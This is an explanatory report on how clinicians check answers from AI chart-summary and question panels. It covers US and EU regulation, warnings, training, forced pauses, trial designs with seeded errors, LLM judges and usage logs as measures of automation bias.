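Source links help only if clinicians use them. Hospitals can try to encourage this by warning clinicians about errors, training them, or making them pause before they accept an answer. Regulators in the US and Europe already rely on clinicians to review what such software produces, so it matters a good deal whether these measures work.

### The FDA's test for exempt software

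In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
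3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it works and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as missing data. A panel that followed this advice would show the doctor treating the woman with the head injury which parts of the chart it had not searched.

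It is hard to tell which question panels qualify for the exemption. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, and it does not count software that only displays medical information as decision support. An LLM does more than display a chart, because it selects and rewords information. It can also produce a recommendation if a doctor asks, for example, whether the patient should restart apixaban. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, but clinicians can ask questions the developer did not intend it to answer.

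The FDA also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". Few chart summaries could be guaranteed to meet that standard, because they may use only a small share of the notes.

Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A doctor deciding whether to reverse a blood thinner faces such a decision. But a general-purpose panel is not built specifically for emergencies, so its developer could argue that this rule does not apply.

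### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the first January version, the FDA previously expected such software to offer more than one option. It now does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This makes automation bias more of a concern, because the same kind of advice misled radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

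The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by another law firm, Covington, reports that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software there too and still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Cooley's lawyers object that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. This is thin support, but the FDA could have cited much better evidence from medical experiments of the past 15 years. Its more specific claim, that the bias increases when people must act urgently, is less well supported because the evidence on time pressure and workload is mixed.

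The larger problem is that the fourth criterion concerns what a professional is able to review. People often don't review what they could, or they review it and still follow the wrong advice, as the prescribing experiment showed. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. A test of whether users can find and understand the basis for a recommendation would be useful, but it would not reveal whether they notice when the recommendation is wrong.

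### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically.

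Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own. Janhonen and colleagues describe a crossover study in which clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, even though it had. A clinician can know about the bias in general and still not recognise it in the decision she is making.

Whether Article 14 covers a chart summary depends mainly on whether the software is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs this assessment. Software that only stores records or runs a simple search is not a device. An AI chart summary falls between these, and its classification depends heavily on its maker's stated purpose. A tool marketed for calculating bleeding risk is much more likely to count as a device than one marketed for finding old letters.

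Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. With either start date, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of such software.

### The end of a disclosure duty

The US government is removing a duty to give users background information about some AI tools in certified records software. From January 2025, developers had to make available a list of 31 facts, often called a model card, about any predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the facts included the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope and descriptions of its training data. Users had to be able to see a plain-language description directly or through a link.

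The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule known as HTI-5 on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), HHS says it aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the model card requirements, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirements.

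Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule, reports that HHS's health technology office justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the change. Some argued that the cards were for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, who can now get the information only by asking for it in their contracts. HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

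Both sides are probably right about who read the model cards. A description of training data could help a hospital choose between two products, but it is of little use to a doctor on a night shift, who can't learn from a model card whether a particular patient stopped apixaban in May. The duty's direct effect on chart summaries is less certain, because the duty covered predictive tools and a plain summary makes no prediction.

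The change is also somewhat inconsistent with guidance from the FDA, which is part of HHS. The FDA recommends that exempt software provide much of the same information so that clinicians can review its advice independently. Another part of HHS has now dropped a similar requirement, partly because clinicians rarely looked at the information.

### Standing disclaimers

The simplest warning is a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." It takes almost no effort to add, and new users may learn something from it. But it appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt.

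No published trial appears to have compared clinicians reading chart summaries with and without such a disclaimer. The prescribing experiment gives a rough idea of its limits, since the students made most of their errors despite a similar warning. Every student received the warning, so it may have helped somewhat, but much of the problem clearly remained.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 members of the public answer a logic or estimation question alone, then again after seeing an LLM's advice. Some participants saw the advice with a disclaimer, others with its uncertain parts highlighted or its final answer left implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because participants also used good advice less. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

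In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning about possible inaccuracies made participants better at detecting the hallucinations without significantly reducing their belief in the genuine answers. But their whole task was to judge accuracy. A doctor reads a summary in order to treat a patient, and she may stop noticing the warning after seeing it for a month.

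### Doubting more and doubting better

These two experiments suggest different effects. A warning can make a doctor doubt everything a little more, or it can help her tell right statements from wrong ones, and a simple count of rejected errors would not distinguish between the two.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 statements over several weeks, and 50 of them are wrong:

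| | No warning | General warning | Warning about a likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements accepted (of 950) | 931 | 855 | 931 |
| Wrong statements accepted (of 50) | 40 | 36 | 25 |

The general warning leads her to question 80 more statements, but 76 of them are right. If she spends 90 seconds searching the chart for each, she needs two hours to catch four more errors, or half an hour per error. The more specific warning leads her to question only 15 more statements, all of them wrong, which takes less than 23 minutes. No real warning would be that precise, but she would still do much less searching if only half the statements it led her to question were wrong.

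The general warning may still be worth having for a dangerous drug. A clinician who questions a correct statement and looks it up loses only time, but one who has no time to look it up and disregards it may lose a fact she needed, such as a real penicillin allergy. Lower trust is therefore safer when the record is easy to check.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A panel can also express doubt about a single answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and provided answers from a fictional AI search engine for some of them. When the AI began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically non-significant effect.

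This is encouraging, but the participants were not clinicians. Clinicians may also resist the wording. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues interviewed and observed 12 clinicians using AI tools to work through complex written cases. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language, whatever form the tool took. They also disliked having to open layers of a display to find what they needed, so few might read caveats that a panel put behind a button.

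Expressions of doubt help only if they appear beside the answers that are likely to be wrong. Placing them there is difficult when the source is clear but out of date. If the model adds them to every answer, they become another standing disclaimer.

A doctor can act on a warning that identifies the likely error. For apixaban, the panel could state that its answer comes from a medication list copied in June and that it has not searched for later changes. The software could generate this warning from the note's date and the search settings, without relying on the model's estimate of its own confidence. The doctor would then know to look for newer letters. If the warning appeared only for old medication lists, most of the summary would have no warning.

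There is little direct evidence on this kind of warning in chart summaries, but there are reasons to expect it to work better than a general one. In the paediatric emergency trial, physicians corrected wrongly expanded abbreviations less often than any other type of error. A note showing the original letters beside each expansion would remind the doctor that "MS" has other meanings, and would let her compare the two without searching for anything.

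Removing a source of error is sometimes better than warning users about it. Duke prohibited Scout's dose-total calculations instead of warning users to check every total. A warning would have depended on thousands of users noticing when a plausible total was wrong.

### What training has achieved

Shah and colleagues cite a survey across several institutions in which 94% of physicians thought training was necessary for using LLMs safely. Stanford requires ChatEHR's users to watch a short video on its features, how to word questions, and the importance of verifying outputs before using them for decisions. Of the 114 people who gave feedback, 99 felt the video had prepared them to use ChatEHR.

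Duke requires a course that takes about 11 minutes on average. Yeh and colleagues report that 2,671 practitioners had completed it by 6 August 2026, and that 77.9% of them had used Scout by then. The median time from finishing the course to first using Scout was 1.7 days. Scout saved an estimated 3.6 minutes per case in Duke's trial, so using it for three cases would save about as much time as the course takes.

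These results show that a hospital can train thousands of clinicians without putting them off the tool. Neither hospital has reported whether trained users check more or catch more errors. Both made training a condition of access, so they have no obvious untrained group for comparison. Users may feel prepared because they know what can go wrong, or because the video has convinced them that the tool is safe.

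Longer training does not guarantee protection either. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, but wrong LLM advice still misled them. A clinician can learn in a course that LLMs hallucinate and still fail to recognise a wrong date, because nothing about the date looks wrong.

Training may work better if people experience a failure themselves. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered software failures during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but still not thoroughly enough. The study was small and did not involve medicine, but it fits the idea that over-reliance is partly learned carelessness.

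Hospitals already have suitable material for such exercises. Stanford knows that ChatEHR has confused laboratory values and the order of events, and Duke has examples of wrongly added doses. An 11-minute course could include three summaries of invented patients, each with one of these errors, and then show users which ones they missed. Users would learn what the errors look like, and perhaps that they miss more of them than they expected.

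The effect might fade as users see hundreds of correct answers. Shah and colleagues recommend teaching people how the tool fails, and they support users with a discussion channel, coaching and group sessions on writing prompts. Hospitals could use these to repeat the exercise with new errors. A reminder about a real mistake found last month would probably hold a doctor's attention better than the original video.

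### Making the clinician think first

A required pause, sometimes called a cognitive forcing function, keeps a person from accepting an AI's answer immediately. The software can ask for her own view before showing the AI's, delay the AI's answer, or make her review selected items before continuing.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which predates current LLMs. In it, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the suggestions did, but did not eliminate it.

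Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose its panel by user satisfaction could end up with the version that protects patients least. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped people who do not.

A question panel resembles the on-demand design, because the doctor sees an answer only when she asks. Scout's median response time of about 40 seconds is also a kind of delay, but a delay is useful only if the doctor has something to think about. If she does not know what else to consider, she will probably spend the wait reading a message about another patient.

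### Clinical tests of pauses

Having clinicians record their own view before seeing the AI's has had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but the radiologists found the AI less useful.

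This looks more like lower trust overall than better judgement. The radiologists may have wanted to defend the findings they had already committed to. The sample was small, and reading an animal's X-ray is a different task from reading a patient's chart, but the result is a reason not to assume that independence always improves accuracy.

A trial with an LLM was more favourable to AI help in general, but found no clear benefit from having clinicians answer first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases. The LLM gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's, then compared the two and pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the LLM went first, 82% when they went first themselves, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The LLM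 scored 90% alone, so the trial gives little information about which order protects better against its wrong answers.

Rahdari and colleagues tried a pause based on writing a referral note, a familiar task that doctors may mind less than a pop-up. Seven clinicians used LLM-based tools as they liked. They mostly looked up facts with simple prompts, skimmed the output for one detail that confirmed what they thought, then moved on. Five others first wrote a note to a specialist and used it as their prompt, and they engaged more deeply. The groups were tiny, and the study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

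Lopez and colleagues found that LLMs pick up errors from a clinician's reasoning, so if a doctor uses the note as the prompt and it contains the mistaken assumption that the patient takes apixaban, the panel may repeat the error. She could still get the benefit of thinking first by writing down her view but leaving it out of her question.

Recording a view first also suits judgements better than facts. An emergency doctor who has never met a patient has no opinion on whether the patient takes apixaban, so making the doctor guess would achieve nothing. But she could list what would make ibuprofen risky before she reads the summary. If her list included an earlier stomach bleed, she would have a reason to look for one even if the summary left it out. This could help with omissions, which disclaimers and source links barely address, but it has yet to be tested.

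### Extra work and workarounds

Required pauses would take back some of the time that clinicians use the panel to save. A 30-second pause on each of ChatEHR's roughly 300 daily queries would take two and a half hours a day across all users, only 5% of the 50 hours that Stanford estimates ChatEHR saves. The pause would still irritate a doctor who wanted one laboratory value and would otherwise have had it in 20 seconds, because it would more than double the wait.

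Pauses can also harm patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination can cause bleeding. After the alert, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

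The trial is unusually strong evidence that a forced interruption can change what clinicians do in real care. However, the interruption changed behaviour by making an action difficult, and it did not help clinicians recognise the patients for whom the action was right. A panel that did not show an answer about blood thinners until the doctor had opened three documents could cause similar delays in an emergency.

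Milder requirements are easy to work around. If the panel requires a reason before it shows an answer, a busy doctor can type a full stop. If she has to tick a box confirming that she checked the source, she can tick it without looking. The hospital would then have a record of a review that never happened, which is worse than no record. She may also copy her question into an outside chatbot that has no required pause.

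Clinicians would probably tolerate pauses better if they were rare and tied to a decision. When a doctor orders a drug to reverse apixaban, for example, the software could show the latest documents that mention apixaban and ask her to confirm when the patient last took it. She would have to check only one fact, at the moment when an error would do the most harm, and she could override the request if the patient was deteriorating.

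The choice of documents matters as much as the pause. Requiring her to open the source of the panel's answer would only lead her back to the June clinic note. A search for the newest documents that mention apixaban under either name could still rank the May letter below the copied June list. The software would have to look for statements that the drug was stopped and show those first.

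## How to test and monitor a question panel

Source links, warnings and pauses are meant to change how clinicians check a panel's answers, but hardly anyone has measured that checking. One experiment could establish whether panels help clinicians catch errors. Hospitals that already have a panel also need to know whether their clinicians still check what they read, and the figures they collect now don't measure this well.

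### Four groups and seeded errors

The experiment would randomly assign clinicians to four groups. Everyone would see the same patients and could open any document in the record, but each group would have different help:

1. no AI
2. an AI chart summary
3. a summary and a question panel
4. a summary and a panel whose answers have source links

Comparing clinicians who have only the summary with those who also have the panel would show whether follow-up questions help them catch errors or deepen automation bias. A third group, working without AI, would provide the baseline.

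The summaries would contain seeded errors, both false statements and omissions. Kahl and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the larger threat, so a trial that seeded only false statements could miss most of the problem. The summaries also need correct statements that look wrong, such as that a 29-year-old marathon runner takes a blood thinner, because otherwise a clinician could get a perfect score by rejecting everything odd.

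The trial should score decisions, because clinicians without a summary have no statements to reject. The summary for the 74-year-old woman with the head injury might still list the apixaban that her cardiologist stopped. A clinician who decides against a reversal drug has caught the error, no matter how. For an omission, the decision might be whether to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient whose summary leaves out a stomach bleed. The control would be a similar patient who has never had one.

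Researchers can test a panel more fairly with errors the summary tool made itself than with errors they insert by hand. If they change a potassium level in the summary, the panel will read the correct level in the record and expose the mistake nearly every time. That would make the panel look better than it is, because real summaries and panels can make the same errors. To collect real errors, the researchers could run the summary tool on many charts, have clinicians find the mistakes, and use those summaries unaltered. The panel would then repeat each error as often as it does in practice, and the researchers could record when it did.

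The number of seeded errors is a compromise, since too many would invite the criticism Sánchez made of the mammogram experiment. One unsupported claim per summary is not unusual for current tools, but one per summary that could change a patient's treatment probably is. The researchers could seed no errors in some summaries and two in others, so that participants don't learn to expect exactly one.

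### Trials that come close

No published or registered trial appears to have compared these four groups. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used the closest method. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. But the trial tested whether a nudge reduces automation bias, and the cases were short descriptions with no long record to search.

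*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) combined AI summaries with a chat interface for health professionals working on cardiac risk. It found that the summaries made no significant difference to usability and slightly lowered workload, but neither measure shows whether anyone noticed a mistake.

Trials of real summary tools have similar gaps. UCLA registered workload as the main outcome of its trial of Epic's summaries, and the other outcomes include time, satisfaction and patients' experience. The University of North Carolina plans to randomise 150 outpatient specialists to get a summary tool called Evidently either immediately or after eight weeks. The trial's outcomes also concern workload, time and experience, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)*. NYU Langone's planned trial of its drafting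 tool will measure note quality and charting time, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

Any of these trials could add a test of error detection fairly cheaply. For example, at the end of the eight-week North Carolina trial, both groups could spend an hour on the same simulated patients, using summaries with seeded errors. If the clinicians who had used the tool for two months missed more errors than those new to it, that would be good evidence that familiarity makes clinicians less careful, which a single laboratory session cannot test.

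### Better judgement or more suspicion

The trial needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of seeded errors that clinicians catch. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct control items that they wrongly reject. As with warnings, a higher hit rate may reflect only more suspicion, so researchers combine the two rates into a measure of discrimination:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

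The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A *d′* of 0 means clinicians reject right and wrong statements equally often. The *d′* measure comes from signal detection theory, the subject of a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets. Papers on overseeing LLMs, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), still cite the book.

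Suppose clinicians with only the summary catch 50% of the errors and wrongly reject 10% of the controls. These are three invented results:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Panel, if it improves judgement | 65% | 10% | 1.67 |
| Panel, if it only increases suspicion | 65% | 20% | 1.23 |

Both versions of the panel raise the hit rate by 15 points, but only the first improves judgement. In a trial without controls, both would appear successful.

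In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians thought that no citation supported the answer from CORA, the study's LLM system, they rejected 92% of its wrong answers and 66% of its right ones (*d′* = 0.99). When at least one citation seemed to support the answer, they rejected 34.8% of the wrong answers and 23.1% of the right ones (*d′* = 0.34). These *d′* values are rough because the rates for wrong answers come from physicians who were right at first, and the rates for right answers come from those who were wrong at first. Physicians clearly rejected far fewer answers of both kinds when a citation seemed to support them, but there are too few decisions to be confident that they also became worse at telling wrong answers from right ones.

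*d′* treats both kinds of mistake as equally important, which they rarely are, so the trial should publish both rates as well.

### How many clinicians it would take

To detect a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 65%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group needs roughly this many judgements of seeded errors:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

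A slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 170 judgements per group. That would be enough if each judgement came from a different person, but a careful clinician will catch more errors throughout, so ten judgements from one clinician contain less information than ten from ten clinicians. If one clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the number must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 323 judgements, or about 33 clinicians judging ten errors each, which makes 132 clinicians across the four groups. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made a similar allowance when they analysed the answers of their 20 residents.

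Those numbers are a minimum. If five of the ten errors are omissions and the researchers want to analyse them separately, each group needs about 48 clinicians. Showing that *d′* has risen from 1.28 to 1.67 takes even more, because the false-alarm rate is also uncertain. A standard approximation gives about 480 judgements of errors and 480 of controls per group, or roughly 90 clinicians judging ten of each.

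A first trial could therefore compare the summary alone with the summary plus the panel, using about 180 clinicians. That number is feasible, since the experiment with the deliberately misleading LLM recruited 225 physicians. Having each clinician work under both conditions would reduce the number further, but someone who catches an error in the first half may be more suspicious in the second.

Waiting for the AI to make errors on its own would be very inefficient. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but the physician was right at first and CORA wrong in only 48 of them. Physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of those cases (confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). To get enough wrong statements without a very large trial, researchers have to insert them deliberately or pick charts where the tool has already failed.

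### What ratings and automated judges miss

Users' ratings are the easiest data to collect once a panel is in use. About 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback. In Scout's three-month pilot, users rated 4.2% of answers, and Gao and colleagues report that 62.5% of those ratings were positive. Low ratings help find faults, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it, so the most dangerous errors are the least likely to appear in the ratings.

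Stanford and Duke also use a second LLM to judge their systems' statements. Most of the claims that Duke's judge flagged were supported by the record, and sometimes the judge had missed evidence that Scout correctly cited. It flagged all six claims that had a problem, but six claims are a very small test. A judge that catches only 54% of such claims would still catch all six about one time in 40.

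Such a judge can still be a useful first filter. In Duke's sample, people would have had to review 17 claims instead of 187. The judge can also track changes over time. Shah and colleagues estimated 2.49 unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary in July 2025 and 2.33 in the autumn. A difference that small might reflect a better system, easier charts or chance.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLMs as judges. The judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but their reliability varied a lot between tasks. They can also favour longer answers or text from related models, and can share the weaknesses of the model they check, so a hospital should at least use different models to generate the output and to check it.

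### When clinicians check the facts

Clinicians, the obvious standard for testing a judge, often disagree with one another. For *VeriFact*, 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements against the records of 100 hospital patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. Agreement was highest, at 88.5%, for short claims taken from LLM-written summaries, and was only 66.6% for whole sentences written by humans.

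When at least one clinician judged a statement "not supported", agreement was between 31% and 34%. These figures overstate the overall disagreement because they cover only statements that someone doubted. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. Still, all three can rarely have agreed that a statement was unsupported. If a hospital has one doctor review a sample of answers, its error count will depend partly on which doctor it picks. Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, would be much safer.

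The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the task, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need almost two and a half hours to check a summary with 60 statements.

The *VeriFact* software agreed with the clinicians' settled verdicts up to 92.7% of the time, and its developers conclude that it probably checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because a verdict settled by majority vote is less noisy than one clinician's opinion, and an individual clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague. But the software used Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, and a current one may well do better.

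### Time saved and time felt

Stanford's pilot of AI discharge summaries shows the risk of relying on what users say. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 hospital physicians received drafts by email every morning from a tool called MedAgentBrief and were free to ignore them. More than 65% of the physicians felt that the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The record system's time logs showed much smaller savings. According to epocrates, median documentation time fell for five of seven physicians, by up to 2.9 minutes, and the change was not statistically significant.

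Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that the researchers think revising a draft felt like less effort than writing from scratch. That is a real benefit, and the physicians' average exhaustion scores also fell. But if clinicians can misjudge how long a task took by ten minutes, hospitals should not put much faith in clinicians' impressions of how carefully they check.

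Duke may have a similar gap. In a survey of 100 Scout users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, while the trial measured 3.6 minutes saved per case. Everyday tasks may be longer than those in the trial, so both figures could be right.

The pilot's safety data have the same weakness. Physicians gave feedback on 100 of the 1,274 drafts and reported omissions in 25 of those 100. The study describes the missing content as identifiable during physician review, but it counted only omissions that physicians had noticed and reported. Some of the missing information came from laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes, or from events after the overnight draft. Researchers could check the drafts against those data and events without relying on physicians to notice omissions.

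### Duke's approval stages

Duke has the most detailed published system for approving the reusable prompts that clinicians save in Scout. Yeh and colleagues describe four stages, with more evidence required as more people use a prompt:

| Stage | Users | What Duke requires | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | The user checks the output every time | The user |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least 5 patients | Local team |
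| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including for safety, and teaching material | Local team, with central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone with that use for it | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an LLM judge | Health system |

The principle is sensible, because a faulty prompt does more damage when hundreds of people use it. Good records also help. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt with its response and citations, so staff who find a defect can identify the users it may have affected.

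The numerical thresholds are weaker, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them. With five patients, a success rate above 85% means all five must pass, assuming Duke scores each case as a pass or a fail. A prompt that fails on one chart in five would still pass this test about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Thirty runs are much better, but they would still miss a fault that affects 1% of charts about 74% of the time. Teams could improve their chances of finding faults by choosing difficult charts, such as those of patients who recently stopped a drug.

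The stages also cover only a small part of what clinicians do with Scout. Saved prompts made up 19.0% of tasks, and two of the 752 saved prompts had completed health-system approval by August 2026. For the remaining tasks, clinicians typed or pasted prompts, which no stage covers. The clinician's own check is therefore still the main safeguard for most tasks.

### What logs could measure

Stanford already counts how often staff open, view and copy the reports from its automations, and it could do the same for ChatEHR's answers. Combined with the record system's log of opened documents, the panel's log could supply several more measures, though each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

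| Measure | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources opened soon after an answer | A steady fall over months | Users have learned which answers need checking |
| Other documents opened after an answer | Almost none, even before risky orders | The doctor knows the patient |
| Specialists' letters opened per new patient | A drop once the panel arrives | The panel finds the relevant passages |
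| Risky orders after an answer with no document opened in between | A large share of such orders | The doctor read the chart before asking |
| Answers that a later medication review contradicts | A rising share | The patients have become more complex |

Documents that the panel did not cite are especially informative, because a doctor who opens one has looked beyond the panel's own evidence.

The medication review is promising because it doesn't depend on the doctor noticing anything. In many hospitals, a pharmacist goes through each patient's medicines soon after admission. If the panel answered that the woman takes apixaban and the pharmacist records the next day that she stopped in May, software could detect the conflict and send it to a reviewer. Over a few months, this would give the hospital an error rate for one important kind of question.

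All these measures need a comparison. If doctors open four notes per new patient, that is worrying only if they used to open more. Even a drop from nine may not matter if the other five were duplicates. A hospital that introduces a panel in stages could randomly choose which departments get it first and compare them with those still waiting, which is no longer possible once everyone has access.

A trial in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya shows how a log can be used to check whether clinicians act on warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports the trial of AI Consult, a tool that reviews a clinician's decisions and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. The researchers counted the visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35–40% both with and without the tool, which suggested that clinicians who had it often missed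 the alerts or didn't act on them. Later, the share was lower among clinicians with the tool, and they made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

A hospital could adapt this for a panel that warns about old sources. The log would record whether the doctor opened a newer document before ordering a drug that depended on the answer. For the first month, the software could generate the warnings without showing them, so the hospital could measure how often doctors look for newer documents unprompted.

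These measures would become less useful if managers made them targets, since a doctor can raise her checking score by opening sources without reading them. They are better for comparing versions of the panel than for judging individual doctors. Regular sessions with seeded errors on simulated patients would still be necessary, because a log can record that a doctor opened the letter from May but not whether she read the line about apixaban.
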